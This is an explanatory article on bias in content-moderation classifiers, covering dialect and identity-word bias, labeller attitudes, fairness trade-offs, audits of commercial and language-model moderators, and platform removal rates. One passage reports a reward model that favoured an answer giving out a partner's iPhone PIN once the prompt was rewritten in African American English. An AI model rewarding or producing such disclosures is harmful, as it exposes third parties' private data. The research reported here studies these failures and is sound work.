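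Without extra information, workers answered "yes" for 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English. This fell to 33.1 percent when they knew the dialect and 30.1 percent when they considered the author's race. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. The tweets were the same, so some of the original labels must have reflected what the workers didn't know about the speaker. However, about three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also can't show which answers were right.

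Labellers' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own views. Some posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as one whose writer called disliking black doctors a "preference". People who scored higher on an established scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). A classifier trained on these people's labels would miss much of the abuse aimed at Black users.

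Raters' beliefs mattered much less for harmless posts in African American English. The correlation between holding racist beliefs and calling such a post racist was only 0.09, and Black and white raters did not differ measurably in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swearing or slurs. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, but race again made no measurable difference. Hiring more Black labellers may therefore correct these labels less than expected, and it may be more effective to explain the dialect to all labellers.

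The same team compared the raters' judgements of the prejudiced posts with Perspective's scores. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that the tool reflected one group's view more than the other's.

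### The examples

A classifier can learn a bias even if every label is correct. Jigsaw's engineers discovered this when early models trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the scores to words that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but 0.5 percent of all comments.

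About 9.6 percent of the comments in the test sample were toxic. In the whole collection, 50 of every 10,000 comments contained the word "gay", and if the collection had the same toxicity rate as the sample, about 29 of those 50 were toxic. A model that learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity would often have classified its training comments correctly, but it would also have flagged comments in which gay people simply mentioned that they were gay.

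The imbalance varied between words. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" was four times as common. "Black" was slightly more common, appearing in 0.7 percent of toxic comments and 0.6 percent of all comments, and "atheist" was slightly less common. The classifier learned which groups Wikipedia's abusive commenters often insulted, and then penalised harmless posts that mentioned those groups. In principle, the model could have used the surrounding words to tell insults from self-description, but its training data contained too few harmless comments with these words for it to learn the difference.

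### Languages with few examples

For many of the world's more than 7,000 languages, developers have hardly any labelled examples. A classifier trained on little data in a language can miss abusive expressions that weren't in that data, and it can flag ordinary speech that resembles abuse.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five freely available systems on test posts in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a list of offensive words to current language models built for safety checks. One group of posts expressed hatred without slurs or swear words. Another group was harmless but looked similar to the hateful posts, for example because the writer was arguing against a hateful statement.

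The word list missed every hateful Hindi post because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the language's usual script, while the test posts used Latin letters, as much informal Hindi does online. It also flagged none of the harmless Hindi posts, so an audit that counted only false positives would have made Hindi speakers appear to be the best-treated group.

More capable models didn't solve this. One measure is the chance that a system scores a hateful post above a harmless look-alike, which would be 50 percent with random guessing. Between a small model and a much larger one in the same family, that chance rose from an average of 65 to 81 percent in nine of the languages, but only from 55 to 59 percent in Arabic, and it stayed at 54 percent in Hindi. The larger model missed 63 percent of the hateful posts in Arabic and 77 percent in Hindi, compared with 9 to 24 percent in the other languages.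 Another model, trained on both Arabic and Hindi, did no better at telling the posts apart in those two languages. So even if Meta's new models cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, as the company claims, they may not work equally well in all of them.

Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that sells a different method of detecting harm, and three of their systems were designed to check requests to chatbots, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But none of the eleven languages is severely neglected, and the gaps may be larger for languages that are. More data wouldn't remove every bias. English has the most data of any language, yet classifiers still misclassified African American English because they were trained on labels from people who had misread it.

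### The threshold

Suppose harmless posts score 0.30 on average in dialect A and 0.40 in dialect B. In both dialects, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.15. The platform removes every post that scores above 0.70, regardless of who wrote it.

For dialect A, the threshold is 0.40 above the average score, or 2.67 standard deviations, and 0.4 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. For dialect B, it is 0.30 above the average, or two standard deviations, and 2.3 percent lies beyond it. The difference of 0.10 in the average score makes a wrongful removal about six times as likely for dialect B. A normal distribution thins out quickly in its tail, so a small shift in the average pushes many times more posts over the threshold.

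| Threshold | Harmless posts flagged, dialect A | Harmless posts flagged, dialect B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 4 times |
| 0.70 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 6 times |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 9 times |

Raising the threshold helps speakers of both dialects, but it helps speakers of A proportionally more. A company could accurately announce that the gap had shrunk from nearly 7 percentage points to about a third of a point, and a critic could reply just as accurately that the ratio had more than doubled.

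In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an older public toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. Most scores in both groups were close to zero, with a long tail of higher ones, so the bell curve is only an approximation. At every threshold except the very ends of the scale, the model flagged more of the tweets in African American English. Ghimire counted all of these flags as false positives without checking the tweets, some of which may have been abusive.

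A standard accuracy test can miss a shift like this. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores comments containing the word "short" higher than those containing "tall" or "average", whether or not they are toxic. Within each set of comments, a toxic comment outscores a harmless one 93 percent of the time. When the sets are mixed, the figure drops to 79 percent, because some harmless comments about short people outscore toxic comments about tall people. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed measures that compare groups' whole score distributions, so that the choice of threshold doesn't hide a bias.

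The effect of inflated scores also depends on how the platform uses them. If it deletes comments above the threshold, inflated scores for comments with the word "gay" make it harder to discuss gay life. If it reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments with that word may appear sooner than others.

### Reward models

Large language models add another set of human judgements. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers commonly train it further to give the answers people prefer. People can't rate millions of answers, so a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores the answers instead. A platform that moderates with a language model may inherit the reward model's errors, even if the platform's own policy and labels are sound.

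Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a newer name for African American English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to translate them all into the dialect. They checked how often each reward model still gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 did worse in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, the reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but when the prompt dropped "is", as the dialect allows, it gave the higher score to an answer that provided the PIN.

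All 17 reward models also steered conversations away from African American Language, giving higher scores to answers in mainstream English when the prompt was in the dialect. A language model trained on such scores would learn to treat mainstream English as better than African American Language.

The evidence is weaker for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, some reward models scored the mainstream version higher, slightly more models scored the African American version higher, and several showed little difference. Reward models rarely score texts like these, which had no prompts and came mostly from social media. But the machine translations were somewhat unnatural, so part of the penalty may be for awkward writing. Mire and colleagues did not test moderation either, so their results give a reason to check whether a language model enforces a policy equally well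 across dialects, but they don't show that it fails to.

### What would equal treatment mean?

Bias is harder to remove because people disagree about what an unbiased system does. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

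Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. When two groups have different rates of the thing a system predicts, a system that is equally precise for both must have unequal error rates, unless it makes no mistakes. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of white defendants.

The proof is an identity, an equation that holds for any system that sorts cases into two classes:

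FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In moderation, the symbols mean the following:

- p is the share of a group's posts that break the rule.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the precision: the share of flagged posts that really break the rule.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of violating posts that the system misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of allowed posts that it flags.

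The equation follows from counting posts. Out of N posts, pN break the rule, and the system correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a precision of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N posts that don't break the rule gives the false positive rate.

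Suppose the system has a precision of 0.8 and misses 20 percent of violations in both groups, but 5 percent of group A's posts break the rule and 10 percent of group B's do:

| Per 10,000 posts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violating posts flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Allowed posts flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 2.2% |

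A member of group B who follows the rules is twice as likely to have a post removed as a member of group A who does. If the platform held the false positive rate at 1.1 percent for both groups, precision or the share of violations caught would have to differ between them. If it still caught 80 percent of the violations in each group, its precision for group B would have to rise to 89 percent, and a flag on a group A post would be almost twice as likely to be wrong as a flag on a group B post. If it kept precision equal, it could catch only 38 percent of the violations in group B. People who read group B's posts, many of whom may belong to group B, would then see far more abuse.

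Some other definitions of fairness have problems too. A platform could flag the same share of each group's posts, but if it flagged 5 percent of both, it would miss at least half of group B's violations. It could instead calibrate its scores, so that a score of 0.7, for example, means the same chance of a violation in either group. Chouldechova cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration generally conflicts with giving both groups the same average score for harmless posts and the same average score for violating posts.

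A company can use this result to defend unequal error rates as inevitable only if the groups really break the rule at different rates. If the groups break it at the same rate, the conflict disappears, and unequal false positive rates must come with unequal precision or unequal rates of missed violations. The measured rate of rule-breaking also depends on the labels. Because workers had called most of the tweets in African American English offensive, a large gap in false positives was hard to avoid in any classifier trained to agree with them. The workers may have been wrong about the tweets, even though the arithmetic was sound. In part of their work, Sap and colleagues instead assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another, and acknowledged that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

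### What debiasing can change

Debiasing methods work best when they correct the data. To stop a model from associating "gay" with toxicity, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained words overrepresented in toxic comments. They matched the new passages to the old comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. They then filled sentence templates with different identity words and measured how much the false positive rate for each word differed from the overall rate. The total deviation fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, but most of the deviation remained, and the method only helps with words that someone has thought to list.

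Bias against a dialect is harder to correct because dialect runs through a whole sentence. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested existing debiasing methods on swear words, slurs, mentions of identity and African American English, and found that the methods had limited success. Correcting the biased labels worked better than debiasing a model trained on them. This is what we would expect if the bias began with the labellers, since training a model to match biased labels pushes it to relearn the bias.

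Removing information about a group from the model can even make its decisions more biased. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) studied a classifier that guessed people's occupations. Standard methods for removing gender bias from the classifier's numerical representations of words sometimes increased the bias in its decisions, because they left a cleaner signal of gender elsewhere. A small adjustment to the method fixed this with little loss of accuracy. The task was not moderation, but the result is a good reason to test a debiased system's decisions instead of assuming they have improved.

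A platform could also set a separate threshold for each dialect. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.80 for dialect B would lower its false positive rate to 0.4 percent, the same as dialect A's at 0.70. The effect on how much abuse the platform catches depends on how the classifier scores abusive posts. If abusive posts in B also score 0.10 too high, the platform would catch the same share in both dialects. But if abusive posts average 0.75 in both, with the same spread as before, it would catch 63 percent of the abuse in A and only 37 percent in B. The platform would also have to guess the dialect of every post, which users may not want a company to do. Sabadin and colleagues recommend treating a fix for false positives as unfinished until someone has measured how it affects the group's protection from abuse.

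None of these methods can determine whose judgement the labels should represent. Sap and colleagues suggest that developers record labellers' attitudes and model their disagreements instead of averaging their labels into one verdict. A platform could then see that a post offends some groups of readers and not others, but it would still have to choose whether to remove it. Debiasing also can't correct a biased moderation rule. Facebook had to rewrite its rule before it protected black children.

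## Do moderation classifiers make more mistakes about some groups' speech?

In most tests, they do. Researchers feed a classifier posts that people have judged, count its mistakes and compare the results between groups. Older classifiers and several commercial services flag too many harmless posts that use African American English or mention gay people, Jews or Muslims. They also miss much of the abuse aimed at some of these groups. Current language models make few mistakes on a standard English test, but two of four recent ones missed noticeably more abuse of women than of other groups. Models built for safety checks still do badly in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

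### Dialect and banter

In 2019 Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the classifiers trained on each collection predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English. Davidson's team warned that such systems would do the most harm to the groups that abusers most often target.

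In-group banter causes similar mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults partly to cope with real hostility, and the service scored the insults as if they were sincere.

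The ratio between the two dialects' average scores in Ghimire's test was 1.8 to 1 for toxicity and 8.8 to 1 for the model's "identity hate" label, although both identity hate averages were low, at about 0.046 and 0.005. The model's developers now recommend a successor, which Ghimire didn't test. Software had sorted the tweets by dialect, and nobody had matched them by subject or tone, so part of the gap may reflect what people were tweeting about. The test shows that a freely available model still had a large gap in 2025, but it didn't measure the gap in the systems that platforms use.

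One of Ghimire's examples does compare two sentences that differ only in the man's religion. The model gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68 and gave the same sentence about a Muslim man 0.90. With a threshold of 0.70, a platform would flag only the second sentence.

### Five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from other companies. They send each comment to the company's server and get back scores for categories such as hate or insult. Neither the websites nor outside researchers can inspect the models. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) therefore tested five of these services by sending in chosen texts and working out what raised or lowered the scores. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Jigsaw's Perspective.

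The texts came from four collections. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open abuse. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, focus on implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or swearing. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The table gives the error rates for one collection of each kind:

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
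|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a far larger share of implicit hate than of open abuse. Google's service caught most of the open abuse in Civil Comments, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Each of the five services flagged at least 41 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain, a dataset of short posts.

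Perspective's good result on Civil Comments is somewhat suspect because Jigsaw published that dataset. Jigsaw's documentation reports nearly perfect performance on its own test data, which is consistent with the Civil Comments result but not with the others. A vendor's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how its service will handle a customer's posts.

Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one 83 percent of the time, yet it missed 75 percent of the hateful texts and flagged only 1 percent of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Of the five companies, only Jigsaw gave customers much advice on choosing a threshold.

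### The same groups, silenced and unprotected

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups mainly by how often each moderation service rated hateful posts as more harmful than harmless ones. Guessing would score 50 percent. For each group, they mixed posts about that group with an equal number of randomly chosen posts. On the ToxiGen dataset, Microsoft's service scored 71 percent for women but 49 percent for LGBTQIA+ people, and Amazon's scored 86 percent for women and 69 percent for LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's did slightly better for LGBTQIA+ people (86 percent) than for women (82 percent).

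However, the order of the groups depended on the collection. On HateXplain, Amazon's service scored 90 percent for LGBTQIA+ people, higher than for any other group. One collection is therefore not enough to rank the groups from best to worst treated.

The highest error rate was for posts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 such posts from ToxiGen were hateful, but Google's service flagged 385. Even if it caught all 200 hateful posts, it also flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

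Posts about different groups also differ in content, so the team ran a second experiment in which they changed only the identity word in thousands of sentences, comparing "Being gay is great" with "Being straight is great", for example. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while the broader term "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Muslims and Jews often scored higher than words for Christians. Words for Latinos mostly scored lower than words for white people. This may not benefit Latinos, because Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the services were trained on too few examples of abuse aimed at them.

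Classifiers can make both kinds of error about the same group partly because they rely on identity words. A harmless post that mentions gay people gets too high a score because it contains the word "gay", while a hateful post that uses a coded expression gets too low a score because it doesn't. Better training data might fix both errors, but changing the threshold can't, because any threshold low enough to catch the hateful post would also flag the harmless one.

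### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Counter-speech answers or condemns hate, often by quoting it, so it contains the same words as the hate itself. So do posts in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. To see how much these posts contributed to the services' mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues read 928 wrongly flagged posts and 1,086 missed ones, and sorted them by the apparent reason for the mistake:

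| Service | Counter-speech, share of wrong flags | Reclaimed slurs, share of wrong flags | Implicit hate, share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Google | 9% | 0% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 4% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| Perspective | 9% | 0% | 24% |

These figures are shares of each service's mistakes, not error rates, so Google's zero doesn't show that it handled reclaimed slurs well. Google's service made so many other mistakes, especially on posts that merely described a sensitive subject, that reclaimed slurs hardly appeared in the sample.

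Measuring a classifier's error rate on one kind of post requires a test with a known number of those posts. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains 3,728 short English test cases, each designed to check one ability. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems in the original study, two of them commercial, correctly judged only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless cases containing reclaimed slurs, and the commercial systems did worst. Yet all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many friendly posts with swear words but few with slurs.

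A small safety model from 2025 did only somewhat better. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, it flagged 52 percent of the reclaimed slurs and about 65 percent of the counter-speech.

### Do the systems react to words or to conduct?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems both over-flag harmless messages and miss abusive ones because they judge the wording of a message instead of what the message does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats". A strange adult might send this to a 13-year-old to isolate the child, while an older sibling might send it to keep a birthday present secret.

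The two messages in the example are identical, so a human reviewer who saw only the text couldn't tell them apart either. The reviewer would need information about the sender and the rest of the conversation, which a platform could supply only by examining more of its users' private messages.

The team's experiment with hateful posts without slurs and harmless posts that resemble them, in eleven languages, is a better test. It compared each system with individual native speakers, and the system did reliably worse in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The best English result was 87 percent, against 99 percent for people. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where people had called 55 percent of the supposedly harmless posts hateful, so the human standard was unusually low.

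These results show that the systems do worse than people, but not that they react only to words. The word list did no better than guessing, as the theory predicts. But the larger language models averaged 81 percent in nine of the languages, which is hard to explain by word matching alone, because many harmless posts contained the same identity words or quoted the same insults as real hate. Their failure in Arabic and Hindi may have more to do with a poor command of those languages.

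Language models differ from each other too. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on identical content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they judged harmful. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether it is a mistake to flag such sentences depends on the platform's rule.

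So the theory describes word lists and older classifiers well, but language models only in part. Its other claim, that a system built to detect harmful behaviour would treat language communities more equally, has not been tested. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set that contrasts harmful and harmless versions of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams.

### Have language models closed the gaps?

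The gaps are now much smaller on English hate speech. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four current Chinese models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four scored above 95 percent when the share of hateful cases they caught was averaged with the share of harmless cases they left alone. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on some of its test cases, which would inflate their scores.

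HateCheck includes 325 hateful sentence templates with seven versions each, one for each of seven groups. For each model, Wang and Song compared the share of hateful sentences it missed about one group with its average for the other six, using the same templates. Hy4 missed 8.3 percentage points more of the sentences about women, and DeepSeek missed 4.4 points more. GLM's gap was only 1.6 points, and MiniMax showed no clear gap. Classifiers from 2021 made about twice as many mistakes about abuse of women as about abuse of other groups, so the problem is old, but some developers have nearly solved it.

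The models also gave reasons for their verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful because it expressed a personal dislike of one individual. When the sentence was about trans people, Hy4 classified it as hate speech because it expressed aversion to a whole group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught it about others. The verdicts were inconsistent whether or not these explanations were accurate.

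Giving the models a written definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected trait didn't reliably reduce the gap for women. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition covered national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and it clearly widened Hy4's gap for immigrants, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 cases that Hy4 had previously caught, its responses now cited the absence of immigrants from the definition. Companies that moderate with a written policy should therefore check how it affects groups it doesn't mention.

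GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 wrongful flags on statements about Black people were for reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the excess in wrongful flags for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Reclaimed slurs remain a problem, but simply naming a group now causes far fewer wrongful flags than it did in the commercial services of 2024. The handling of counter-speech has improved less evenly. MiniMax still flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quoted hate to challenge it, about 16 percent, with no marked difference between groups.

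It is harder to tell whether the dialect gap has shrunk. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that some language models changed their verdicts. The share of changed verdicts varied by ethnicity, though larger models changed theirs less often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) treats the penalty for African American English in safety filters as established, but relies on earlier research. Progress on HateCheck doesn't settle the question, because HateCheck mainly varies the group a post is about, not the writer's dialect.

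*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested open and proprietary language-model moderators and found that they still had trouble with nuanced hate speech and with implicit gender and racial bias.

### Other languages and political views

Even if a classifier were equally accurate in every language, its measured error rates would differ by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10 percent and each had 100 test posts, the best and worst results would differ by about 9 percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues allowed for this in their comparison of eleven languages. For the larger of their two related safety models, the gap in wrongful flags was 11 points, about what chance would produce. The gap in missed hate was 69 points, compared with the 24 expected by chance. Speakers of the badly served languages were therefore mainly losing protection from abuse, not having more of their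 harmless posts flagged.

The team also reports that PolyGuard, a model trained for moderation in 17 languages, made both kinds of error in Arabic. It flagged 69 percent of the harmless Arabic posts, more than in any other language, and missed 16 percent of the hateful ones, a higher share than in any language except Hindi. But the team calculated that chance could explain PolyGuard's differences between languages in wrongful flags, so only its poorer protection of Arabic speakers from hateful posts is well established.

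Classifiers may also make more mistakes on some dialects of a language than on others. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect judge which were sexist. They then scored several models from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.84 on the Moroccan comments, 0.78 on the Saudi ones and 0.74 on the Egyptian ones. Four models specialised in Arabic did worse, scoring 0.51 to 0.61 on the Egyptian comments. The mix of comments and the strength of the dialect didn't fully explain the lower Egyptian results.

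GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller Arabic classifiers, which the researchers had trained on labelled comments, had overall scores only about 0.03 apart but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments about gender, including religious advice on modest dress. The smaller classifiers missed sexism without insults, such as prescriptions for how women should behave. A platform that used GPT-5.6 Terra would therefore silence more religious speakers, while one that used the smaller classifiers would leave women less protected.

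The evidence on political bias is less direct. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned language models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to identify hate speech. A small Llama model flagged 57 percent of the posts aimed at right-wingers when it had a left-wing persona and 43 percent when it had a right-wing one. In two larger models, each persona was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. One of these models flagged 63 percent of the posts aimed at right-wingers when it had a left-wing persona and 76 percent when it had a right-wing one. These results show that instructions can push a moderator towards one side, but they do not show which side, if any, it favours without them.

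### From a test score to a removal

All these error rates depend on labels that people dispute. When Hartmann and colleagues reread the posts that the services had supposedly flagged by mistake, they judged 2 to 13 percent, depending on the service, to be hateful and were unsure about another 9 to 17 percent. In the Arabic study, the three native speakers disagreed about 31 percent of the test comments, and the models made more of their mistakes on those.

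Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about the rule. All four of Wang and Song's models disagreed with HateCheck's label in 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." This isn't hate speech under HateCheck's definition because it targets no protected group, but many platforms would remove it under a rule against harassment.

Paired sentences have a different weakness, because changing one word can change more than the group. One post in the commercial audit was a complaint about Muslim immigration to a town. The paired version, about Christian immigration, is grammatical but no longer refers to a familiar political argument. Dialects are even harder to pair. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, so "he is working" is not an exact translation. A classifier that scores the two sentences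 differently may be responding to the meaning as well as the dialect.

These tests measure the scores that classifiers give posts, not whether websites remove them. They usually apply one fixed threshold to a single message, without the conversation around it. About half of the posts in the commercial audit's collections were hateful, a far higher share than on most websites. The *New York Times* and the publisher Vox Media both use Perspective, but they can treat the same score differently.

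## Are some groups' posts removed more often on live platforms?

Some groups lose more posts and accounts than others. In American surveys from 2020, transgender, conservative and Black users reported unusually high numbers of removals. After that year's election, Twitter suspended far more of the users who had promoted Donald Trump than of those who had promoted Joe Biden. Activists have documented heavy losses of Syrian war footage, and Facebook staff admitted to wrongly enforcing the company's terrorism rules in Arabic. But outsiders can rarely tell whether software, a reviewer, another user's complaint or the rule itself caused a removal. A group can also lose more posts even when the platform isn't biased against it.

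### What users say they lost

In autumn 2020 Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 adults in the United States about the past year. Had a social media site taken down a post or an account of theirs for reasons they disagreed with? The team deliberately recruited extra transgender people, ethnic minorities and conservatives, so the overall rates (29 percent for posts and 12 percent for accounts) don't describe the American public. The comparisons between groups are more useful:

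| Group | Lost a post | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (neither transgender nor non-binary) | 26% | 10% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

After adjustment for age, income, education and other traits, the odds of losing a post were 3.2 times as high for transgender people as for everyone else, and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. The odds of losing an account were 4.0 and 2.9 times as high, respectively. Black participants were also more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16 percent compared with 10 percent), but the racial difference in lost posts could have been due to chance. Only 29 people called themselves very conservative, too few to distinguish them reliably from moderates.

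A second survey asked 207 people from the three groups to describe the content they had lost. Among the 70 conservatives, 14 described posts that the researchers judged clearly false, many of them about Covid-19, compared with 2 of the 66 transgender participants. One conservative had written that he hated LGBT people, and he insisted that this was the truth, not hate speech. Fourteen transgender participants had lost posts labelled as "adult" content, although the posts apparently followed the site's guidelines. One of these participants had posted videos of cats playing with feathers. Another ten transgender participants had lost posts criticising a dominant group, including someone who wrote "Men are trash" about their own sexual assault. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

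Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives' removed posts mostly broke the rules, while those of transgender and Black users mostly complied or fell into a grey area. The contrast is less clear for Black users, who described another 11 removals of adult material that did break the rules. The researchers judged all of this from users' descriptions, without seeing the posts. All of the researchers are politically liberal, as they acknowledge, and a conservative team might have sorted some of the descriptions differently.

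The wording of the question also matters, because someone who accepted that a deleted post had broken the rules would have answered "no". If one group is more likely to dispute removals than another, the survey would show a gap even if platforms removed the same share of both groups' posts.

Of 200 participants who had lost a post, 68 percent thought the platform had removed it, 23 percent blamed a volunteer moderator and 14 percent were unsure (some chose more than one answer). These answers don't distinguish removals by software from removals by paid reviewers.

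The role of software is clearer in an internal Facebook study that Haimson and colleagues describe, because the system studied would have disabled accounts by itself. In 2019 the company's researchers found that this system, proposed for Instagram, was 50 percent more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50 percent figure doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken Instagram's rules.

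### Unequal suspensions under a neutral rule

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted in October 2020 about the US presidential election, half using #Trump2020 and half using #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

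Before the election, the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the other group, based on eight professional fact-checkers' ratings of the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Fact-checkers may lean left, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, which gave the same result. A rule against misinformation that ignored politics would therefore have led to more suspensions in the Trump group.

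The suspension rates differed by a factor of 4.4, close to the difference in links, but this doesn't prove that the links caused the suspensions. Twitter may have suspended some of these accounts for spam or harassment, and an article on an unreliable site can still be true. Mosleh and colleagues say their analysis doesn't rule out bias. They studied Twitter's sanctions as a whole, so they can't tell which resulted from software and which from staff decisions or user reports.

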